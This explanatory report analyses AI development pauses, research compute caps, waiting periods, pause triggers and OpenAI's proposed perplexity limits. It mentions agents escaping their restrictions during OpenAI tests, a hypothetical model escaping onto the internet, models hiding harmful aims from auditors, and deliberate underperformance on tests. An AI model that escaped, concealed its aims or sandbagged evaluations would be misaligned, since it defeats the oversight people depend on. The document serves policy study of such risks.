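Post-training also continues. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of a model's errors in predicting text. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* describes other ways to improve a model without a new pretraining run, such as giving it better tools or distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

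According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and to use the time to find better training methods. The same presumably applies to Anthropic's own delay.

The effect of a pause therefore depends at least as much on what a company stops as on how long it stops. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, distinguishes a company that halts only its frontier training runs from one that also halts small-scale capability research and moves the staff to alignment or products. The second company has few new methods ready to use when it resumes, so the pause should delay its progress by much closer to the pause's full length.

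### A toy calculation

Suppose a company's next model would speed up its research by 5 percent (the numbers in this example are invented). If the company postpones the model by 42 days and keeps working at its old speed, it loses about 0.05 × 42 = 2.1 days of research.

The result depends heavily on the 5 percent figure. The table also shows the delay in calendar days, which is smaller because the company makes up the lost work at the faster speed once the model arrives. For a speed-up of s, the calendar delay is 42 × s / (1 + s).

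| Speed-up from the missing model | Research lost, in days at the old speed | Delay to later research, in calendar days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| 100% | 42 | 21 |
| 300% | 126 | 31.5 |

The pause holds back a lot of progress when a single new model would at least double the speed of research. The calendar delay then approaches 42 days but never exceeds it, because the company keeps working at the old speed throughout.

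A speed-up of 5 percent per model may already be an underestimate. If four successive models had produced all of the yearly doubling in Anthropic's pace that METR estimated, each would have contributed about 19 percent, and a 42-day delay would set research back by about eight days. These figures are probably too high, since more chips and staff must also have contributed. But a delay should hold back more progress as models do more of the research.

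The example counts only the model's contribution to research. Customers, including any who would misuse the model, would still wait up to six weeks longer for it. For someone worried about that misuse, six weeks is closer to the right figure than two days.

### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The AI Futures Project simulates AI research as a loop. It measures a model's capability by "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Research makes the software more efficient, and the speed of research depends on the computing power available for experiments and on the labour of people and AI agents. Better models supply better AI labour, but each software improvement is harder to find than the last. The forecasters run the simulation with many values for the quantities they are unsure of and report the median result.

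They measure delays against two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) matches the best humans at AI research and can fully automate it. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) comes later and can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland gives these median delays for waiting periods of different lengths:

| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic has adopted, if kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
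| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for all frontier developers | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI increasingly takes over AI research and progress accelerates. Anthropic has promised its 14-day wait only as an experiment, so the first row describes more than the company has committed to. The second row assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. Lifland calls these assumptions generous. Both rows show medians of wide distributions, and Lifland calls the uncertainty high.

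The six-week pretraining delay has a smaller effect than the 14-day wait because it happens once, while people still do much of the research. The wait would apply to each new model, including those that did most of the research. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post that modifies the project's model, suggests a possible reason. Models of this type usually apply each new algorithm to all of a company's past training, as if the company had repeated its old runs with the new method. But the company has to train again to benefit, so postponing a run slows progress somewhat more than such a model shows.

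A waiting period can delay TED-AI by more than its own length because the delays accumulate. Each model is developed with weaker AI help, so it arrives a little late, and then it has to wait too. The total delay is still less than the wait multiplied by the number of generations because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. This is why they estimate that a 14-day wait would cause a 37-day delay, less than half of Häggström's 84 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures do not independently confirm Lifland's.

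None of these waiting periods comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain from pacing. The upper estimate of the delay from a 90-day wait is five months. In August the AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer wait, perhaps nine months.

All the estimates for waiting periods assume that AI will greatly accelerate AI research. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks this will happen in 2027, and considers METR's findings at Anthropic substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away without a slowdown. If that is right, a waiting period would begin to matter soon. If AI speeds up research much less than the forecasters expect, a waiting period will delay progress very little, but there will also be less need for it.

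*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead assumes that progress depends on computing power for training and experiments, and it rules out a takeoff driven by software alone. It tracks AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If these assumptions hold, keeping the newest model out of the laboratory would do little to slow progress, but limiting computing power would slow it a great deal.

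### Research compute caps

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a research compute cap, which limits capabilities research to a fixed share of a company's computing power. In their illustration, a company cuts that share from 64 to 19 percent, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent and the share for research with little effect on capabilities rises from 4 to 11 percent. A cap is easier to bear than leaving chips idle because the company keeps them busy and can earn more revenue.

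They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, but they published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any of its details. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use that time to set up something more durable.

The post on tenfold cuts explains in more detail how less computing power slows research. It considers a company that cuts its experiments, automated researchers and final training runs tenfold. Progress initially falls to a tenth of its former rate, then partly recovers because research continues to make the software more efficient. Over the whole takeoff, progress is about six times slower in the median case, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8.

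Under this argument, a company that cuts its computing power by a factor of k slows takeoff by a factor of about k^((a + b) / (1 + b)), where a is how strongly research effort responds to computing power for experiments and b is how quickly improvements get harder to find. Takeoff would slow only as much as research effort fell if improvements never got harder to find (b = 0), and by the full factor k if they got harder extremely quickly, because better software could not make up for the missing chips. With illustrative values of a = 0.55 and b = 1, a tenfold cut in computing power slows takeoff by a factor of about six.

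The same values allow a rough check on the one-year estimate. Going from 64 to 15 percent is about a 4.3-fold cut, which would slow progress by a factor of about three. A takeoff that would otherwise last six months would then last about 18, a delay of a year. If takeoff would otherwise last only two months, the same cap would add only about four months. The delay would also shrink as the company bought more chips, because a percentage cap allows more chips as the total grows.

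*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing power used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For the innovations that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled each year, but Barnett concluded that caps on computing power alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This finding is a stronger argument against limiting the size of single experiments than against capping a company's total computing power, because a company under a total cap has to choose among many small experiments. Still, it suggests that researchers with few chips would find useful methods.

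### Caps and waiting periods compared

A cap slows a company from the first day, even if its human researchers still do most of the work, because it limits the amount of research whichever models assist with it. A waiting period limits only the quality of the AI help, so it has little effect until that help becomes important.

This difference in timing matters because, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), time is most valuable late in takeoff, when the risks are greater and more capable AI can help with alignment. A cap at a constant percentage gains most of its time earlier, when AI is relatively less capable. Keeping new models out of research also delays when an AI could sabotage that research or train its successor to share its aims. If the wait were long enough, the public would get each model before the company used it to build the next one, giving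 society more time to respond.

A company could evade a cap by using unreported computing power for research, or by describing capabilities work as safety work. It could also pay another firm to generate training data, or train on records of its models' work for customers. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

To evade a waiting period, a company would have to disguise how it uses the new model. Auditors would have to judge whether a task counts as AI research, and exceptions for safety work would make that harder. A company might also try to make progress in steps too small to trigger the rule. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes closing this gap by comparing every saved version of a model with the last model that completed its wait. The developer would file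 a digital fingerprint of the version with an auditor, and staff could use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

Under annawang's proposal, the developer could continue training the model during the wait. Also blocking training would slow the developer more, but it would give the developer a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and new algorithms would accumulate unused.

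elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait has more lasting benefits. They think it very possible that they will change their minds, and would support whichever measure was significantly more feasible. Evan Hubinger, whose argument prompted their post, prefers to block internal deployment. IFP, the Institute for Progress, would also move computing power and staff from automated AI research to customers and new applications, but only after that research passed a threshold for severe risk.

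### Catch-up after a pause

Some opponents of pauses argue that slowing down now leads to dangerously fast progress later. They call the potential for progress that builds up in the meantime an "overhang". According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute would have this effect only if it ended suddenly or someone evaded it, and if progress could then return to roughly where it would have been without the limit.

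Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) explain in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a limit on pretraining leaves a company with algorithms it has discovered but not used, which rivals could steal. A compute cap leaves it with chips it can move back to capabilities research, and a waiting period leaves it with capable models it has not yet used for research.

If a company stops training new models for three months but continues its research at full speed, its first model after the pause benefits from three months of discoveries at once. People get three more months with the older models, but safety staff lose the chance to study the intermediate model the company would otherwise have built. The larger jump makes it harder to predict the new model's behaviour from the last one's.

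The danger grows with the length of the pause. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes this argument about an international slowdown lasting into the 2030s. Companies and countries would accumulate chips and publish algorithms that they were not allowed to use. A single project that secretly broke the agreement could then reach superintelligence within a week, and the number of projects able to do so would increase each year. Far fewer unused chips and algorithms accumulate during a six-week delay at one company.

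There is little direct evidence of catch-up. The pauses of 2026 were short and partial, and other work continued around them, so it is not possible to tell from later releases how fast progress would have been otherwise. However, the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 shows that a better training method can considerably improve a model without better pretraining. Barnett's figures also make it likely that ideas would accumulate during a stop in large training runs, since researchers can develop some of them with little compute.

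Larsen and colleagues accept that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, but argue that this does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Developers could lift the limits gradually or keep them in place, and limits on algorithmic research would leave fewer unused ideas to exploit later. This answers the claim that pauses are always self-defeating, but it does not guarantee that limits will be lifted gradually, particularly if a company ends its pause because a rival has overtaken it.

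The value of the time gained also depends on how developers use it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51 percent, and a 25 percent chance to 14 percent. This does not delay capabilities at all. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best reduced the chance by no more than one additional percentage point.

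The benefit in Gan's model therefore comes almost entirely from the additional safety work. The probabilities are assumptions, and Gan limits how long any capability may be delayed, so the result is weak evidence about a pause of several years. It also holds only if more computing power can speed up safety research. For short pauses, though, it suggests that Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical employees to safety and security may matter more than the six weeks.

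### What a company would have to measure

The most important unknown is how much each new model speeds up research. A company could give the new model to some teams and the previous one to others, then compare how long they take to reach similar results. Anthropic can also run a cruder test by comparing the speed of its research just before and just after its 14-day waiting period ends. Two weeks is a short time in research, so it would need to combine results from several models.

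The evidence on how computing power affects research is also weak. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect by polling AI researchers, and the post on tenfold cuts lists it as one of the main sources of uncertainty, after the current rate of software progress. A company could get better evidence by giving similar projects different computing budgets and comparing their results.

Testing a cap would also require reliable records of what the chips are doing. In the web version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) would have companies log each job's owner, chip type, running time, and code or data. Staff and AI classifiers would separate capabilities work from everything else, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. Dean and Larsen believe extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat.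 If that means 6 percent of all its computing power, a company under a 15 percent cap could still secretly do 40 percent more research than the cap allows.

To measure catch-up, a company would need to list the methods it discovered during a pause and test how much they help on small models. It could then compare its first large model after the pause with the earlier trend. If that model were back on the trend, the company would have caught up completely. Outsiders would have to guard against models deliberately doing badly on such tests. The AI Futures Project thinks they could detect this by training the models further on AI research tasks. METR has already measured part of this catch-up at Anthropic. Jurkovic wants outside organisations to assess progress, automation and the use of computing power to prepare for a pause.

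## What should decide when a pause starts and ends?

A rule for pausing needs one condition for stopping work and another for restarting it. Developers and their critics have mainly discussed four triggers: an incident, a dangerous capability, the lack of a convincing safety case, and a technical measure shared by all developers. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure. Perplexity could give an earlier and less disputed signal than the other triggers, but it doesn't capture companies' progress after pretraining. No company has yet promised to pause at a particular perplexity value.

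Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in operation, so its supporters can claim benefits that no real mechanism would deliver. Pause rules are hard to define partly because they have to combine several judgments. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the abilities to restrain AI development, evaluate its risks, and make new capabilities safe. A pause is a form of restraint, but deciding when to start it requires evaluating risk, and deciding when to end it requires knowing how far safety has improved.

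| Rule | What starts the pause | What ends it | Who judges | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | A model causes harm or escapes its restrictions | A repair and further testing | Usually the developer | Look less hard for incidents, or call them minor |
| Capability threshold | Tests show a listed dangerous ability | Safeguards that match the ability | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Test the model with too little time or poor tools |
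| Safety case | Auditors do not accept the argument that a model is safe | A better argument or a safer model | Outside auditors or a regulator | Select favourable evidence or lenient auditors |
| Shared measure | A model reaches an agreed score | An agreed advance in understanding or monitoring AI | Whoever controls the test text | Improve the model in ways the score misses |

### Incidents and capability thresholds

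OpenAI paused twice in 2026, each time because of an incident. A rule that requires a pause after an incident is easy to defend in public, but it penalises a company for discovering its own problems. OpenAI's agents escaped during tests, and a company that had to stop training after every such escape could avoid pauses by running fewer dangerous tests or watching its agents less closely. To remove that incentive, the rule would also have to require a minimum amount of testing and monitoring.

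A capability threshold can stop work before anyone suffers harm. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August because of what the model seemed able to do. But a threshold covers only the dangers people have thought to test for, and it fails if the model does not show its full ability in the test. The pause ends when the safeguards are good enough for the capability, and someone still has to make that difficult judgment.

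### The dispute over safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Amodei favours a rule of this general type, which would block models whose safety and security have not kept up with their capabilities. In the passages Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes that companies assess the risks every time they start training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could then block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

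On the same day as Amodei's essay, the AI Futures Project published an argument against this approach, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026). It describes a system in which a company has to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover thinks AI development urgently needs to slow down, but that this system would slow it too late or not at all.

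Westover first imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. Even with such a box, he argues, it would be a mistake to block only the deployments it flagged as dangerous. A thief could steal the company's algorithms and use them to build a dangerous model elsewhere, even if the company never built one. Waiting until danger is close also leaves no margin for error. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected.

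Westover's second argument is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make judgments without a principled basis while under great pressure to let the work continue. He expects that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Regulators might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety, because it is hard to write down a standard for a good safety case.

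Good test results may not be enough. Suppose, for example, that auditors think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has harmful aims and would hide them. All safe models pass the auditors' tests, but so do half of the harmful ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is harmful falls only to about 11 percent. To get it down to 1 percent, the tests would have to catch about 24 out of every 25 harmful models. Nobody knows how to measure that rate for models that are good at hiding their aims.

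One outside assessment gives Westover some support. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it had a high level of access and could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, which left researchers at both organisations uncertain. Judging whether a model is safe is presumably harder than judging how fast a company is working, and the public would again have to trust the auditor's reading of evidence it could not see.

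Westover also thinks that a promise to stop later makes international agreement harder. Other countries have little reason to believe such a promise, whereas a company that makes a sacrifice by slowing down now shows that it is serious. A pause that begins whenever auditors reject a safety case could also surprise governments and leave them too little time to negotiate.

As a stopgap, he would prefer rules that do not depend on judging each model. One would bar companies from using any model made in the last six months for AI research. Another would bar them from using any model made after January 2026 for research, and a third would cap the compute they use for research.

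Some of Westover's criticism does not apply to Amodei's proposals, which cover training as well as deployment and include security in the risk assessment. Westover's colleague Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models, although he expects contested judgment calls. The objection about evidence is much harder for Amodei to answer, because his plan works only if someone can tell whether safety has kept up.

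However, Westover's rules avoid that judgment only at the start. He wants to use the time to develop a science of risk assessment, and somebody would have to decide when that science was good enough to relax the rules. Until then, a company that made its models much safer could not move faster, so the rules would remove the incentive Amodei wants to preserve. Westover says a minor drawback of safety cases is that they might pause AI for too long and let an adversary get ahead, but fixed restrictions could do the same.

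### How perplexity works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity, written L, shows how well those probabilities matched the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token given the preceding text)

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and ln is the natural logarithm. Perplexity is e to the power L. Lower values are better. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

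Take the line of computer code "total = 0", and suppose that each of its three parts is one token. If a model gives them probabilities of 0.25, 0.8 and 0.5, then:

L = −(1/3)(ln 0.25 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.5) = (1.386 + 0.223 + 0.693) / 3 ≈ 0.77

The perplexity is about 2.2, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives a reason to care about this number. He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly use intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to compress a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are mathematically equivalent, because a computer needs fewer bits to store text that it can predict well. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to about 1.43 bits per token, and one of 0.76 to about 1.10. To predict the next line of a program, a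 model has to keep track of what the program does, so better prediction plausibly brings wider abilities.

### What OpenAI published

Pachocki's essay of 22 November 2026 gave figures that OpenAI had not previously published. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company has tracked perplexity since at least 2019. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that the essay covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. Before post-training, OpenAI tested each model on the same text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the models' training data.

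The main values appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last two columns below convert them.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | above 45% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
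| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

The conversion assumes natural logarithms, which are standard for training loss. With base 2, GPT-3.5's perplexity would be 1.99 instead of 2.69, but the order of the models would be the same. The choice of test text matters more, because these numbers measure how well the models predict OpenAI's code, and comparing them with another model's score on novels or web pages would be wrong.

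The differences look small because they are averages per token. The gap between 0.91 and 0.76 is 0.15, which adds up to 15 over a passage of 100 tokens. The better model therefore gives the actual passage a probability about 3.3 million times higher (e to the power 15).

Cotra and colleagues, who work at METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 per year after February 2026. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the faster rate, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate. Pachocki's proposal is therefore more urgent than it would seem from the earlier rate alone.

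The acceleration may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI concedes it has little held-out text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. The change came well before 2026, so it cannot alone explain a bend in February of that year.

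### The proposal for common limits

In the central passage of his essay, Pachocki asks frontier developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. They would then agree on the next limit and milestone.

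Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. He expects the main current methods of auditing alignment to get worse as models get better at predicting text, and expects models to become more aware of when they are being trained or evaluated. The condition for restarting therefore addresses the danger he expects from the next level of capability. It is more demanding than OpenAI's condition in September, which was to fix a particular gap and test the fix.

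He would keep safety cases. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate these models and how to attack their safety cases by the time anyone first uses the models. The perplexity limit would add a stop that applies however persuasive the safety argument is.

Such a limit has practical advantages. A company can measure perplexity during pretraining, before the model has learned to act as an agent or anyone has used it. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity, is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on the size of a training run would miss. It works the same way whether people or AI agents did the research. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of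 AI Arms Race* (2026), Pachocki prefers perplexity to standard benchmarks, which he considers open to interpretation and easy to game.

The essay does not settle where the first limit should be. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. The curve can show that a model will predict text better than any before it, but not whether it will be able to take over a network. Developers would have to accept a limit at 0.70 as a precaution against unknown capabilities, without proof that 0.70 was more dangerous than 0.72.

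### Why the scores are hard to compare

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers Anthropic's per-token scores. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln p over the passage is 10 for both. If the first company's tokenizer divides the passage into 10 tokens and the second's divides it into 14, their models score 1.0 and 0.71. A rule that all companies pause below 0.75 would stop only the second company, although neither model is better.

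Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this part of the problem, but not the choice of text. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code, and a neat, repetitive codebase is easier to predict than a messy one. A model trained on more code will also do better on code without necessarily being more capable elsewhere.

Mowshowitz thinks it is fine if companies' numbers are not comparable at first, because the change from one model to the next within a company is more informative. That is true for tracking progress, but a common limit would require somebody to work out which score on Anthropic's code corresponded to 0.70 on OpenAI's, and each company would benefit from a generous conversion. An outside evaluator could avoid the conversion by testing every company's models on the same newly written, secret text.

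### What a limit on perplexity would miss

Perplexity measures a model before post-training. According to overfeed.news' summary, Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity, although working through a problem in writing greatly improves what a model can do. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) had already warned that the case for laws based on the scale of pretraining was weakening as companies turned to such methods.

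Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and attributes nearly all of the company's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning. A pretraining limit set in 2023, slightly below GPT-4's score, would probably have stopped very little of that progress. Such a limit would matter more now, since pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

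Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit would not affect. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the perplexity of each one's pretrained base model, correcting for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a line that uses this perplexity and the model's release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

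Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models with public weights improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the progress would have continued without any improvement in perplexity (the 95 percent interval is 35 to 75 percent). If this holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, and it could easily slow it less, because a company that had to stop improving its pretraining would move people and chips to post-training. Ivanov is unsure how well the result transfers, but thinks halving the speed would still be better than nothing and might be the right amount. His scores on code and on web text agreed closely, which weakens the objection that OpenAI tested only on code.

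Companies normally want high test scores, but a company near a perplexity limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it was. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. To fool an auditor, a company would need a subtler method. It might leave text similar to the test out of the training data, or stop pretraining just above the limit and continue much the same training under another name.

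### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December in an article by Kaplan, its chief science officer. Kaplan called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and said he was eager to work on shared measures. Amodei also welcomed OpenAI's release. Both companies have released the same type of data, but The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan considers the scales incomparable because each company tests on its own code.

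Kaplan mainly worries that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage a shift to reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o, about 0.904, but its capability score is 15.5 points higher. Ivanov estimates that the best models with public weights gain 13.3 points a year, so that difference is more than a year of their progress.

Anthropic would rather compare progress on several measures, according to Newsroom America, and Kaplan also wants evaluators inside the companies. Using several measures would make the limit harder to evade, since reinforcement learning that left the loss unchanged would show up in a capability score. But developers would have to agree on how to combine them. If crossing any one limit triggered a pause, a badly designed test could halt a company for no good reason, but if a pause required crossing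 all of them, a company could avoid it by keeping one measure below its limit. Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" allows for a combination, so he and Kaplan may differ more in emphasis than in principle.

### Limits without a number or an enforcer

Altman called the perplexity figures the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and said he hoped the field could agree on common limits. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay asking for limits on AI capabilities. They gave no number for those limits, and The Rupture Brief notes that they named neither an outside verifier nor a government overseer.

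A company can support such a limit without giving anything up, because there is nothing to comply with yet. Publishing the perplexity data was a bigger step, because Pachocki accepts that it gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. In an interview published on 7 December, he said that "we must establish a stopping point", but he also thinks that a company that slows down alone could hand control of the technology to whoever does not. By his reasoning, the measure will not trigger a pause until OpenAI's rivals agree to use it.

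### One model under all four rules

Suppose the developers have agreed on a first limit of 0.70, measured on the same text. A company pretrains a model that reaches 0.72. After reinforcement learning, the model can break into well-protected networks. It behaves well in every test, but auditors find that its written reasoning no longer reliably shows why it acts as it does. If the company then uses the model internally, one of its agents will escape onto the internet in the third month.

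| Rule | Does the work stop? | When can it restart? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Only in the third month, after the escape | When the company has closed the gap and tested the repair |
| Capability threshold | Yes, when tests reveal the hacking ability | When safeguards against hacking are ready |
| Safety case | Yes, before internal use, if the auditors hold firm | When the company can show that the model has no hidden aims, or that it could contain them |
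| Perplexity limit | No, because 0.72 is above the limit | There is no pause to end |

The capability threshold and the safety case both stop the model before it can escape, but they set different conditions for letting it continue. Better network security and filters against misuse might satisfy the threshold within a month or two. They would do little to explain the model's reasoning, so the auditors would still object. If the auditors gave way under commercial pressure, as Westover expects, the model would escape despite the safety case.

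A slightly better pretraining run would reverse the result under the perplexity limit. At 0.70, the company would have to stop before reinforcement learning, when nobody yet knew that the model could become a skilled hacker. Even if the finished model would have been harmless, the company would have to wait for the new monitoring method, and neither a stronger sandbox nor a good test result would let it continue sooner. At 0.72, the same company could use the model at full speed and truthfully report that it was keeping to the common limit.

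## Have companies kept their written promises to pause?

Companies have seldom outright broken a written promise to pause. Usually, they have changed the promise before it applied, or the condition for pausing was never met. OpenAI and Anthropic began making such promises years before anyone proposed a perplexity limit. Most were if-then commitments tied to dangerous capabilities. One of them helped slow the development of OpenAI's Astra in August 2026. Anthropic had withdrawn the best-known promise six months earlier, arguing that one company's pause could make the world less safe if its rivals carried on.

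### The original promises

OpenAI made the earliest of these promises in its 2018 charter, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company worried that the final stage of building AGI could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. It left the details to later agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

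Keeping this promise would require OpenAI to give up its own attempt, which goes further than a pause. But the charter names no one outside OpenAI to judge whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to deserve help. OpenAI has not invoked the clause, even though, according to Karpf, Anthropic was beating it in 2026.

The clause's current status is unclear. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, lists the commitment in its *November update* as having survived the restructuring along with the rest of the charter. But in April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that do not mention stepping aside, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. OpenAI still had the old charter on its website in June.

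In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling its own models or delay deploying them "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures a model required. It used "scaling" to mean making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. The researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the organisation that later became METR, had been developing the general approach.

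The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without human help. A pause would have worked as follows:

1. Anthropic tests a model for warning signs after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from post-training.
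2. It designs the tests to trigger early, when the model would still need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous.
3. If a test triggers and the security measures for the next level are not ready, Anthropic stops training and investigates.
4. If the warning was too cautious, Anthropic writes better tests and continues. If the model is close to the next level, training waits until Anthropic has defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model has already passed it, Anthropic locks down the weights and executives consider deleting them.

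These numbers left a margin for error. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test would be tested again after at most a fourfold increase in effective compute, and it would still need a further 1.5-fold increase to reach the danger level.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

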